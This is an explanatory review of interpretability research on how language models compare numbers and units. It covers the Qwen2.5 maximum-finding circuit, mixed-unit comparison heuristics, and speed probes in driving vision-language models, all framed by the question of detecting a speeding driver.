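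The training covered lines of up to 150 characters. Within that range, the ideal helix explained 93% of the variation in the trained model's count representation, but this fell to 34% when the researchers included counts of up to 300. The method also slightly lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Ordinary finetuning barely changed either score.

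### How a line width differs from a speed limit

Text with fixed line widths is very common in training data. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Michaud and others, in which newline prediction was among the 400 most prominent groups of skills in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models develop clearer mechanisms for tasks that are common in training and that the models perform well. Text that requires a model to check a speed against a limit is presumably much rarer, so a model may have no dedicated heads for it and rely on a more general way of comparing numbers.

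Haiku infers the line width from earlier lines, all of which stay within it. Traffic is a less reliable guide to the speed limit because many drivers exceed it, so a model that inferred the limit this way would learn how fast people drive instead of what the law allows. The legal limit comes from a sign or from a rule about the road and the vehicle. Llama's countdown heads show that a similar mechanism can use a stated limit, but those experiments involved limits on text length.

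The line also never exceeds the limit. Haiku breaks it before "aluminum", which would have brought it to 51 characters, so the number of characters remaining never falls below zero. A speeding driver, by contrast, is already over the limit, and the experiments don't show what boundary heads would do with a count 12 characters past the width.

Unlike a speed limit, a line width has no legal meaning. A word that doesn't fit moves to the next line, and the break predictor mainly makes one token, the newline, more likely. A feature for speeding would have to support many responses, such as answering "yes", estimating a fine or advising the driver to slow down. It would also have to distinguish a maximum speed from a minimum, a distinction that line widths don't involve.

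## How Qwen2.5 finds the larger of two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line by rotating one curve to match another. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers, uses a simpler method to compare two written numbers. They traced this method as the model completed sentences such as "The maximum of 62 and 50 is". Each prompt began with a worked example, in which the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

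If 62 is a speed and 50 a limit, this comparison determines whether the driver is speeding. But the model has to name the larger number instead of answering "yes" or "no", and the prompt doesn't identify either number as a limit.

### From two numbers to one answer

Because Qwen2.5 reads numbers digit by digit, it can first represent the whole of 62 at the "2" and the whole of 50 at the "0", so the researchers measured activations there. Call the first number y₁ and the second y₂. For 62 and 50, the model works as follows:

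1. By layer 13, the vector at the "2" of 62 holds the number's size along one direction, u. The vector at the "0" of 50 holds the size of 50 along another direction, v₂.
2. In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the size of 62 to the position of the "0" and writes it along a third direction, v₁.
3. The residual stream adds the two sizes together in one vector.
4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
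5. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these partial results. They write the outcome, here that the first number is larger, along a single direction.
6. Later layers use this outcome to find the position of the larger number and output the digits there, "6" and then "2".

After the third step, the relevant part of the vector is

x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

The functions f₁ and f₂ rise almost steadily with the number, roughly like a logarithm. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.08, so each pair of numbers has its own point on a plane, with the first number increasing along one axis and the second along the other. The two numbers are equal along a diagonal boundary, and the pair (62, 50) lies on the side where the first is larger.

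Qwen2.5 seems to divide the map into smaller areas, although a single neuron could compute which side of this boundary a pair is on by subtraction, like the hand-built speeding neuron. Some neurons in layer 14 check whether y₁ is less than y₂, but only for part of the range. Others indicate which part of the range the pair is in, for example by responding when the two numbers are close. A neuron that helps to compare 62 with 50 might be inactive for 85 and 70. The neurons that work across the whole range are in layer 15, so a search of layer 14 alone would find only partial comparisons.

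The clean sum of the two sizes also exists only briefly. The first number accounts for 87% of the variation along v₁ just before the MLP of layer 14, but only 35% by the end of the layer.

### Changing the winner without changing the numbers

To test this account, Hindupur and colleagues patched single directions from one prompt into another. Suppose the source prompt asks for the maximum of 62 and 50, and the base prompt for the maximum of 30 and 50. The researchers copy only the component along u, which has length 1:

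x′ = x(base) + u·[u · (x(source) − x(base))]

Patches of this kind usually make the model answer 30, whereas it would answer 62 if it read its answer from u. After a patch from "99 and 61", for example, it gave 12 as the maximum of 12 and 61. The patch makes the first number count as large in the comparison, so the model selects the first position and outputs the digits there, which are still those of the base prompt.

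The researchers counted a patch as successful only if the model gave this wrong answer. This rules out the possibility that the patch simply carried the number 62 into the base prompt, because the model would then have answered 62. The table shows how often patches succeeded on 400 new examples, depending on which number differed between the two prompts.

| What the researchers copied | Position | First number differs | Second number differs |
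|---|---|---|---|
| Direction u, layer 13 | First number | 94.0% | – |
| Whole vector, layer 13 | First number | 0.3% | – |
| Direction v₁, output of head 14 | Second number | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Direction v₂, layer 13 | Second number | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | Second number | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Whole vector, layer 14 | Second number | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| Outcome direction, layer 15 | Second number | 100.0% | 65.0% |

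The results for v₁ and v₂ fit the algorithm well. Each direction affects the comparison only through its own number, while the plane affects it through both. Copying the directions separately worked 67.5% and 88% of the time, not far below the success rate for the plane, as one would expect if the model adds the two directions.

Patching the whole vector scored only 11.5% because the patch also copied digits. After a patch from "71 and 89" into "71 and 52", the model chose the second number but answered 59, combining the 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89. When the researchers checked only the first digit of the answer, the same patch succeeded 98.5% of the time. Copying v₂ alone usually left the digits intact. Qwen2.5 therefore represents a number's magnitude separately enough from its digits for a patch to change one without the other.

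The result for u is harder to interpret. The whole vector contains u, yet copying the whole vector almost never worked, so something else in it must cancel the effect of u. Hindupur and colleagues found u and v₁ with distributed alignment search, and they acknowledge that this method can learn shortcuts that the model does not normally use. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same u (cosine similarity 0.99), which shows that the search is stable but doesn't rule out a shortcut.

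The outcome direction in layer 15 is the closest thing in Qwen2.5 to a feature for v > L. The researchers learned it from examples in which the first number differed and a patch had to switch the answer from the second number to the first. Patching it always worked on those examples, but it made the opposite switch only 65% of the time, whereas a pure signal for which number is larger should work both ways.

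### Twelve neurons that carry the comparison

The MLPs of layers 14 and 15 together contain 37,888 neurons. To find the important ones, Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane of v₁ and v₂ and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in the answer. They did this once for a change in the first number and once for a change in the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both times.

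The researchers then repeated the patch but held these twelve neurons at the values they had without it. The patch became much less effective, so a large part of its influence on the answer passes through them. The model might still work without these neurons, because other components can often take over when researchers disable part of a network. Hindupur and colleagues therefore claim only that the components they found are sufficient to change the answer when patched.

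The model may also compare the numbers by another route. The direction the researchers found for the second number in layer 13 partly reflected which number was larger. Head 14 doesn't copy the first number until layer 14, so some comparison apparently happens earlier. This early signal can't determine the answer alone, because copying the whole layer 13 vector at the second number never changed which number the model chose when only the first number differed.

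### Three numbers and the order of the prompt

The same method extends to three numbers, as in "The maximum of 50, 62 and 40 is". At each number after the first, the model computes whether it is the largest so far. The signal is on at 62, because 62 is larger than 50, and off at 40. At the position of the third number, the vector is again a sum:

x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂) + v₃·f₃(y₃)

Attention head 14 of layer 14 brings in the first number and head 18 the second. A head in layer 20 then attends from the end of the prompt to the position of the larger number. Hindupur and colleagues suspect that the model works backwards to the most recent number whose signal is on, but they haven't established how it does so.

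The evidence is weaker for three numbers than for two. Patches changed the final answer too rarely to be informative, so the researchers measured how much the patches changed the scores of the possible answers. Patching the second number's direction at the third number had little effect, perhaps because the model had already compared the first two numbers. In layer 20, copying just two directions changed the scores as much as copying the whole vector.

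Whether a "largest so far" signal indicates speeding depends on which number comes first. In "The limit is 50 and the driver is doing 62", the signal would be on at 62, and the driver is speeding. In "The driver is doing 62 and the limit is 70", it would be on at 70, but the driver is within the limit. A probe trained only on prompts that give the limit first could look like a speeding detector but give the wrong answer when the speed comes first. To judge whether the driver is speeding, the model would also have to represent which number is the limit.

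### Pairs that the interventions left out

In the patching experiments, the two numbers always differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, as 62 and 50 do. For a limit of 50 mph, the experiments therefore exclude every speed from 51 to 59, which is most of the lowest penalty band in England and Wales.

Qwen2.5 answers correctly for 52 and 50, but it may rely on something else for that comparison. When the first digits differ, the tens are enough to find the larger number, so a direction that mostly tracked the tens could have passed the same tests. Comparing 52 with 50 requires more precision. The layer 14 neurons that respond to close numbers might provide it, but the patching experiments don't show whether they do.

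The researchers also tested the first step of the algorithm on three-digit numbers, using pairs at least 100 apart. Copying u still worked in 80% to 86% of cases, but two searches found less similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. They did not test the later steps on these numbers, or any pair with different digit counts, such as 104 and 90. They also did not test equal numbers, so the experiments don't show what happens along the outcome direction when the speed is exactly 50 in a 50 zone.

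These results all come from one model finding a maximum, but they may help explain how the base version of that model answered the yes-or-no questions Bhardia and colleagues gave it. The most important attention head for those questions was in layer 18, at the end of the prompt. If the model also compares the numbers by layer 15 in that task, this head is probably copying the result from the second number's position. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were organised differently in the same study, so they may not use this algorithm.

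### Numbers that the model has to recall

Prompts often omit the legal limit, so a model that reads about a car on a single carriageway in Britain has to recall that the limit is 60 mph. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) studied comparisons between recalled numbers, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" Earlier, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found that patching along a single direction shifts the birth year or other quantity that a model states.

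El-Shangiti and colleagues looked for such directions at the last token of each name using partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions that predict a quantity well. In Llama 3 8B, five directions explained more than 80% of the variation in birth years, death years and latitudes. The researchers then pushed the vector for the second name along the first of these directions. For birth and death years, this changed far more answers than pushing it in a random direction.

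The effect was weak for latitudes, possibly because Llama 3 already compared them poorly and there was little to disrupt. It got at most 56% of latitude comparisons right, compared with about 75% for birth and death years. Qwen2.5 7B also performed badly, getting at most 58% of birth-year comparisons right, and less than 10% with some wordings of the question.

The experiment shows that these directions affect comparisons, but it doesn't show how the model compares the two values. It counted any changed answer as an effect, so it doesn't show whether a later birth year moved the answer in the right direction. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* found that patching one quantity often had large side effects on others, which suggests that some directions represent large or small numbers in general. An edit intended to raise a recalled speed limit might therefore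 also raise the model's representation of the driver's speed.

In Qwen2.5 7B, pushing the second name's vector stopped having any effect at around layer 16, which is consistent with the account of Hindupur and colleagues. If the model has compared the two values by then, changing one of them at that position should no longer matter.

### Straight and curved encodings

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model can't find a limit by applying linear operations to sizes stored along straight lines, because the result has "no natural threshold". Their argument concerns attention scores, where a head would in effect multiply the speed by the limit:

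score ∝ v × L

A driver doing 62 in a 50 zone gets a score of 3,100, while a lawful driver doing 60 in a 70 zone gets 4,200, so no cutoff on the score can separate speeding from lawful driving. Haiku's boundary heads avoid this problem by using curves.

Qwen2.5 uses attention to move the first number's size to the second number's position, where the two sizes are added as vectors along separate directions. Non-linear neurons then compare them by applying a threshold. The argument about attention scores is correct, but it doesn't apply to this method because attention doesn't make the comparison.

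Haiku makes its final decision in a similar way, using a plane to separate the words that fit from those that don't. The two studies differ mainly in the earlier step, where Haiku uses attention to find the distance to a limit stored elsewhere in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also attribute curves to the lack of room on a straight line for 150 distinguishable values. The Qwen2.5 experiments don't test this explanation because they use numbers at least 10 apart, which are easy to distinguish even on a noisy line. Patching pairs such as 52 and 50 would be a better test. If the straight directions still controlled the answer, the case for curves in number comparison would be much weaker.

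Evidence from other tasks favours curves over straight lines when the model has to produce a value. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is 5 years older than Alice, who is 7. They then moved the model's activations gradually from one answer to another. The output passed smoothly through the values in between when they followed a curve fitted to the activations, but it jumped between values that weren't neighbours when they followed a straight line, which also sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any valid answer.

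The difference between the tasks may explain these results. To output 40, a model needs a vector that later layers decode as 40, and the midpoint between the vectors for 20 and 60 may not be one. Deciding whether 40 exceeds 30 only requires determining which side of a boundary the pair is on. A direction along which the numbers stay in order is enough for that, even if the full vectors lie on a curve.

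Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, also found curved representations when they studied addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They compared six possible shapes for each quantity, including a straight line. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (which combines two circles). Intervening on only the few directions a shape occupies had about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions the probe found.

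However, Kumar and colleagues concluded that in 81% of 1,330 cases, the quantity under study had inherited its shape from related quantities, such as the digits of the two numbers. When they removed the directions of those related quantities, the evidence for the shape became stronger in only the other 19%. A curve that seems to represent the margin between a speed and a limit could similarly come from the digits of either number.

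Neither study used Qwen2.5, so the contrast between straight and curved encodings could come from differences between the models as well as between the tasks. The closest evidence comes from Bassi and Tomar, who looked for attention heads in Qwen3-4B that rearrange ordered values. For levels of indentation in code, the heads that did this most strongly kept the values in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do for character counts, and the correlation with the true order was at least 0.77. For the sizes of written numbers, they did not keep the order, and the correlation was at most 0.23. This suggests that Qwen models don't treat written numbers like positions in a text, although Bassi and Tomar measured size only to the nearest power of ten and did not test the model's answers.

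Curves can also appear for reasons unrelated to calculation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to patterns in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The researchers proved that this regularity arranges the months in a circle in simple models of word meaning, and that the circle can remain even without sentences that mention two months together. Qwen2.5 could have acquired its curve of numbers in a similar way, whether or not the curve helps it compare them.

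## Comparing quantities in different units

In the experiments on Qwen2.5, the larger numeral was always the larger quantity, but this is not always true when the units differ. Most countries use metric units throughout, but the UK measures temperature in degrees Celsius and speed in miles per hour, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) notes. A British driver in France may therefore have to compare a speed in mph with a limit in km/h.

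In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how models compare lengths and masses given in different units. They asked seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They concluded that the models rely mainly on two cues, one from the numerals and one from the units, and that exact conversion to a common unit doesn't fully explain the answers.

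### The quantity margin

Let the two quantities have numerals r₁ and r₂ and units u₁ and u₂, and let s(u) be the size of a unit in some base unit, such as metres. Sasaki and colleagues define the quantity margin as

QM = [log r₁ − log r₂] + [log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)]

The first bracket is the numeral difference and the second is the unit difference. With base-10 logarithms, 110 cm and 1.2 m have a numeral difference of +1.96 and a unit difference of −2. These add up to a margin of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. For a speed v and a limit L, this margin is a logarithmic version of v − L that depends on the ratio of v to L. The researchers chose logarithms partly because earlier work suggested that models encode numbers logarithmically.

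The same four terms can also be grouped by quantity:

QM = [log r₁ + log s(u₁)] − [log r₂ + log s(u₂)]

This grouping corresponds to conversion, because each bracket gives the size of one quantity on a common scale. Both groupings have the same total, so a model that added the numeral and unit differences exactly would be as accurate as one that converted. A model that only approximated the differences would make mistakes when they nearly cancelled.

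### Accuracy near the boundary

The researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 groups by margin. The numerals ran from 0.001 to just under 10,000, and the units from millimetres to miles and from milligrams to tonnes. In all seven models, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. The wording of the question and the choice between "cm" and "centimeter" changed overall accuracy but not this pattern.

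Errors when the margin is near zero don't by themselves show that a model combines cues, because a model that converted units with small errors would also do worst there. But these errors matter for judging whether a car is speeding. Sasaki and colleagues count a comparison as near the boundary when the margin is between −0.2 and 0.2, so one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other. For a limit of 50 mph, that includes every speed from just over the limit to 79 mph.

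### Predicting the model's preference

To find out what the answers depend on, the researchers fitted surrogate models, which are simple formulas that predict a language model's output from a few properties of the question. The output was the model's preference, defined as the average log-probability per token of the first quantity as an answer minus that of the second. They fitted each surrogate to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The table shows how much of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference each surrogate explained. A negative score means the surrogate predicted worse than always predicting the average would.

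| Inputs to the surrogate | Metric length, all | Metric length, near boundary | Metric-imperial length, all | Metric-imperial length, near boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quantity margin | 69% | 2% | 78% | −6% |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 69% | 4% | 78% | −6% |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 71% | 6% | 78% | −7% |
| Signs of the two differences | 82% | 76% | 70% | −6% |
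| Whether the differences exceed set thresholds | 84% | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| All heuristic cues | 89% | 69% | 94% | 64% |

For metric lengths near the boundary, the true margin explained about 2% of the variance in the model's preference, while the signs of the two differences (which numeral is larger and which unit is larger) explained about 76%. When the signs conflict, they don't determine which quantity is larger, yet they still predicted the model's preference well.

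However, the contrast between 2% and 76% exaggerates the case against conversion. The surrogates are linear, and a straight line fitted to margins that span several powers of ten is almost flat between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if a model always answered correctly, the line would explain little in that range if the model's preference jumped at zero. The sign of the true margin would have been a fairer comparison, but none of the surrogates used it. Some of the 76% may also come from pairs with the same unit, where the sign of the numeral difference gives the right answer.

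The results for mixed metric and imperial lengths are more relevant to speeds but less simple. Near the boundary, the signs explained nothing and the thresholds explained 30%. The full set of heuristic cues, including which units appear and how they are paired, explained 64%. One likely reason the signs failed is that the sign of the unit difference is the same for a yard and a metre, which are almost equal, as for a millimetre and a mile. The signs still explained 64% for mixed metric and imperial masses, so they do not fail for all mixed units.

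### Changing the two differences inside the model

A surrogate can predict a model's answers without matching anything inside the model. Sasaki and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to look for the two differences in the activations, taking each from a separate source prompt. For example, if the base prompt asked about 9 m and 4 m, they might copy in the numeral difference from "20 cm or 5 cm", which is +0.60, and the unit difference from "7 cm or 3 m", which is −2. The total would be −1.40, so the model should switch its answer from "9 m" to "4 m".

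The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, the first position where the model has seen the whole of both quantities. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, interchange intervention accuracy there rose from 0.88 in layer 8 to about 0.94 in layers 16 and 20. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers compared this hypothesis with three others:

- The model stores the size of each quantity on a common scale.
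- It stores the two numerals and the two unit sizes separately.
- It stores the numeral difference together with the size of each unit.

All three alternatives scored above chance, but lower than the two differences at every layer reported. The two differences also scored higher in the other models and unit settings the researchers tested. The third alternative serves as a control, and its lower score suggests that the unit part of the vector contains more than the identities of the two units.

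These interventions are better evidence for how the model groups the information than for how precisely it represents the values. The researchers predicted each answer from the exact sum of the two differences, and the model usually gave that answer, but rough values could have led to the same answer whenever the sum was far from zero. The test also focuses on the end of the second quantity, so it could miss a converted size that the model stores earlier. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism.

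### The bag of heuristics in arithmetic

The idea that a model combines many simple cues comes from research on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that individual MLP neurons respond to simple patterns in the problem, and that many of them make answers that fit the pattern slightly more likely. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to the range of one number, to its remainder after division or to patterns in its digits. The model produces the right answer, 158, because many of these neurons make it more likely at once. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found neither a general algorithm, such as subtracting column by column, nor a memorised table of answers.

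Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a pattern. When they switched off all the neurons matching one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. More neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of relevant neurons.

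A mechanism that relies on cues can be precise if the cues are many and varied, as with GPT-2's cutoff between valid and invalid years. Sasaki and colleagues argue that comparing quantities depends much more on just two cues, the numeral difference and the unit difference. This could explain why the models do so poorly on close comparisons.

The neurons used for arithmetic don't seem to depend much on how a problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that each of three Llama 3 models uses a shared set of neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in code or words but failed on the equation, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures. The copied activations probably carried the answer, so this doesn't explain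 why the model failed. But it shows that later layers can use the same neurons in each format, which makes it more plausible that the cues found in short questions also matter in a sentence about a driver.

Researchers have not settled how language models do arithmetic, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as an open problem. Some of the competing accounts may overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers could be detecting the helix's period-2 circle.

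### A speed of 50 mph where the limit is 70 km/h

Sasaki and colleagues did not test units of speed, so applying their results to speed limits is an extrapolation. They did test miles and kilometres, which have the same ratio as mph and km/h. If the speed is the first quantity and the limit is the second, a positive margin means the driver is speeding.

| Speed | Limit | Numeral difference | Unit difference | Quantity margin | Over the limit? |
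|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | 70 km/h | −0.15 | +0.21 | +0.06 | Yes |
| 35 mph | 70 km/h | −0.30 | +0.21 | −0.09 | No |
| 75 mph | 70 km/h | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.24 | Yes |
| 60 km/h | 50 mph | +0.08 | −0.21 | −0.13 | No |
| 90 km/h | 50 mph | +0.26 | −0.21 | +0.05 | Yes |

A speed of 50 mph is about 80 km/h, so the first driver is about 10 km/h over the 70 km/h limit. The cues conflict, because 50 is less than 70 but a mile is longer than a kilometre. The driver is speeding because the ratio of a mile to a kilometre (about 1.6) is slightly larger than the ratio of 70 to 50 (1.4).

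The signs of the differences are the same at 35 mph as at 50 mph, although only the second speed is illegal. A model that used only the signs would give the same answer for every speed below 70 mph, but the limit is about 43.5 mph. The results for mixed lengths suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base uses more than the signs for such pairs. It might have a special cue for miles against kilometres, or it might store common equivalents such as 50 mph and 80 km/h, but the experiments don't test this pair of units separately.

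### What cue combination means for an over-the-limit feature

Most questions about speeding give the speed and the limit in the same unit, so comparing the numerals is enough to answer them. A feature for "the first numeral is larger" would therefore look like a perfect over-the-limit feature in any test that used only mph and put the speed first. With mixed units, it would be inactive for a driver doing 50 mph where the limit is 70 km/h, who is speeding, and active for a driver doing 60 km/h where the limit is 50 mph, who is not.

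As with plain numbers, a linear probe may do the final arithmetic itself, so an accurate reading of the margin doesn't show that the model computes it. This caution applies to Sasaki and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B-Base, in which they read the logarithmic margin from layer 18 much more accurately than the ordinary difference between the two quantities.

A model that combines cues could still have an over-the-limit feature. It gives a single answer, so its later layers may contain a signal for the outcome, like the outcome direction in Qwen2.5. But that signal would follow the model's judgement, including its mistakes, so in a close case with mixed units it could be active for a driver who is within the limit.

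### Models that write out the conversion

The main experiments required an immediate answer, and models that reason in writing may work differently. Sasaki and colleagues examined sample outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. When the model was given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it wrote that the first was 45.97 mm and then compared the two numbers. For an easy pair, 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also wrote that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

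Once the model has written the converted value, it only has to compare two numerals in the same unit, which many models do almost perfectly. Researchers would then look for an over-the-limit feature after the converted speed in the model's text, not after the original speed in the prompt. This search could be harder because the relevant information may be spread over many generated tokens.

Other studies suggest that writing out the reasoning helps models handle different units, at least if the models are large. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for facts such as the distance between two cities, in various units. When the usual unit was the kilometre, switching to other units lowered the scores of models with at least 70 billion parameters by 58%. The drop was only 4% when these models explained their reasoning first, although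 this raised the cost by 210%. Smaller models' scores still fell by 42% with written reasoning. Many of the units were rare, such as the Thai wa, and Llama 3.3 70B scored just 4 points lower in miles than in kilometres, so converting between mph and km/h may be relatively easy.

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote word problems so that the quantities were in smaller units than the answer. Two Qwen3.5 models, which typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens, got at least 99.7% right. Mistral Small 4 typically wrote 11 tokens and got 69.9% right. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. For example, it gave the total length of eleven 330 cm boards as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Answer length may not be the cause, because the models differ in many other ways and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1% right with about 53 tokens.

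Written reasoning can also introduce unit errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to maths problems and changed the unit midway, for instance from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. The partial solutions were still correct, but accuracy fell by more than 5% even in mid-sized models. A model could likewise convert a speed correctly and then compare it with the limit as if it were still in the original unit.

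## Speed inside driving models

The language models in the earlier experiments read their numbers from text, whereas a driving model gets the car's speed from sensors or estimates it from camera images. Researchers have found representations of speed inside several driving models, and have changed how some of them drive by altering their activations. But none of the studies covered here probed for a posted speed limit, so they provide evidence about the representation of speed, v, but little about the comparison v > L.

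### Estimating speed from dashcam images

The most detailed results come from Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*. They tested vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, on dashcam frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. There were three tasks:

1. Estimate the speed of another vehicle, marked with a green box.
2. Estimate the speed of the car carrying the camera.
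3. Propose a speed for that car for the next few seconds, which the researchers compared with its actual speed three seconds later.

The main tests used ten general-purpose open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Nine of them received either the current frame or five frames taken half a second apart, and the tenth could accept only one frame.

The models' written answers were hardly more accurate than a fixed guess. The best model's average error for the car's own speed was 10.2 km/h, compared with 10.5 km/h for always answering the median speed of 20.2 km/h. On each of the other two tasks, the lowest error was also within about 1 km/h of the error from a fixed guess.

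Winter and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, using 6,000 examples from separate recordings. In the three models for which they report numerical readings, the probes' average error for the car's own speed was 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, compared with 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the models' answers. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap for bare numbers, but here the model must first extract the speed from images.

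The probes were also more accurate than the models' answers for the speed three seconds ahead, with errors of 7.0 to 8.3 km/h against 10.6 to 14.3. But a probe could do fairly well by reading the current speed, since assuming that the car keeps that speed gives an error of 4.1 km/h. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had predicted what the car would do next.

It is also unclear how the models estimate speed. Probes could identify the car's speed range much better from five frames than from one, but shuffling the earlier frames usually made little difference to the models' answers. Perhaps the models use the amount of change between frames, which indicates speed whatever order the frames are in.

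The answers also do not seem to come from a single internal estimate. When the researchers asked for a speed range in one prompt and a number in another, the two answers clearly contradicted each other in 15.6% of five-frame cases, for example "stopped" in one and 18 km/h or more in the other.

### Boundaries at 1.8 and 18 km/h

For the questions about speed ranges, Winter and colleagues defined a vehicle as stopped below 1.8 km/h, slow from 1.8 to 18 km/h and moderate above 18 km/h. These boundaries equal 0.5 and 5 metres per second, and the researchers did not base them on any law. A probe that sorts speeds into these ranges learns the boundaries from its training labels, so its success shows that the activations contain information about speed, but not that the model represents 18 km/h as a threshold.

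The ranges are also too broad for detecting speeding. Cars doing 30 km/h and 130 km/h both count as moderate, so even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't distinguish the one breaking a 50 km/h limit from the one obeying it.

### An error of 5 km/h near a limit of 50

The numerical probes have no such boundaries, and a researcher could compare their readings with any limit. Suppose that a probe's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the average absolute error is m, the standard deviation is

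σ = m × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25m

and the chance that the reading exceeds the limit L when the true speed is v is

P(reading > L) = Φ((v − L)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. An average error of 5 km/h means a standard deviation of about 6.3 km/h, which is twice the margin of a driver doing 53 in a 50 zone. The table gives the chance of a reading above 50 km/h for three average errors: 10.2 km/h for the best answers, 5 km/h for a typical probe, and 2.9 km/h, which one model achieved after finetuning.

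| True speed | Average error 10.2 km/h | Average error 5 km/h | Average error 2.9 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 km/h | 41% | 32% | 20% |
| 53 km/h | 59% | 68% | 80% |
| 60 km/h | 78% | 94% | over 99% |
| 70 km/h | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With an average error of 5 km/h, the probe would miss a driver doing 53 in a 50 km/h zone about a third of the time, and would wrongly flag a driver doing 47 just as often. A driver would have to be about 10 km/h over the limit before 95% of readings exceeded it. These figures depend on how the errors are distributed. If most errors were small and a few were large, as in a Laplace distribution, the probe would miss the driver doing 53 about 27% of the time.

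The error near 50 km/h could be larger or smaller than the 5 km/h average, because most of the test examples came from slower driving. Half had speeds of about 20 km/h or less, and in a sixth of them the car was stationary.

### Speeds stated in the prompt

In some tests, the prompt also gave the car's true speed. It defined the speed ranges too, so the model only had to put a stated number into the right range. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a speed with a threshold. Winter and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each range equally; guessing would score 33.3%. With five frames, the best model, Qwen3-VL, scored 82.0%, and InternVL2 scored only 26.7%.

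The activations of the six probed models contained almost all the information needed for this task. With one frame and the true speed in the prompt, the probes scored 95.4% to 97.1%, while the models' answers scored 37.2% to 78.8%. As with written numbers, though, the probes may have computed the comparison rather than read it from the activations.

Winter and colleagues also replaced the true speed with one from a wrong range. The median score of the six models fell to 11% for the current speed and 19% for the future speed, both well below chance. The models evidently relied on the false number even though it conflicted with the images.

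It makes sense for a model to trust a stated speed over its own estimate from images if the number comes from a working speedometer. But a model that doesn't check the number against the images can misjudge whether the car is speeding when the number is wrong. A researcher testing for a speeding feature would also need to know whether the feature responds to motion in the images or to the speed in the text.

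### The speed of another vehicle

A system that monitors other drivers would need their speeds, which the general-purpose models represented poorly. With five frames, probes for the marked vehicle's speed range scored 29.1% to 49.7%, compared with 74.1% to 82.3% for the camera car's own speed. Losing track of the vehicle doesn't fully explain the poor results, because marking it in all five frames didn't improve the models' answers, and they named its type correctly 74% of the time.

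Asking about the other vehicle didn't make its speed easier for probes to read. The researchers asked one question about the camera car and one about the other vehicle, and trained probes for both vehicles' speeds after each question. The table gives the median scores across six models.

| Question in the prompt | Probe for the camera car's speed | Probe for the other vehicle's speed |
|---|---|---|
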